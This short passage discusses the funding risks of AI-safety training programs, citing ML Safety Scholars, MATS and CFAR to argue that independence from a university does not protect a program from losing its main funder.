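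A program that separates from a university can still end because it loses its funding, as ML Safety Scholars did. MATS no longer needs a university's permission to hire, but it still gets nearly all its money from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. CFAR was also an independent charity with its own staff and venue when the same funder decided in 2020 to stop supporting it.
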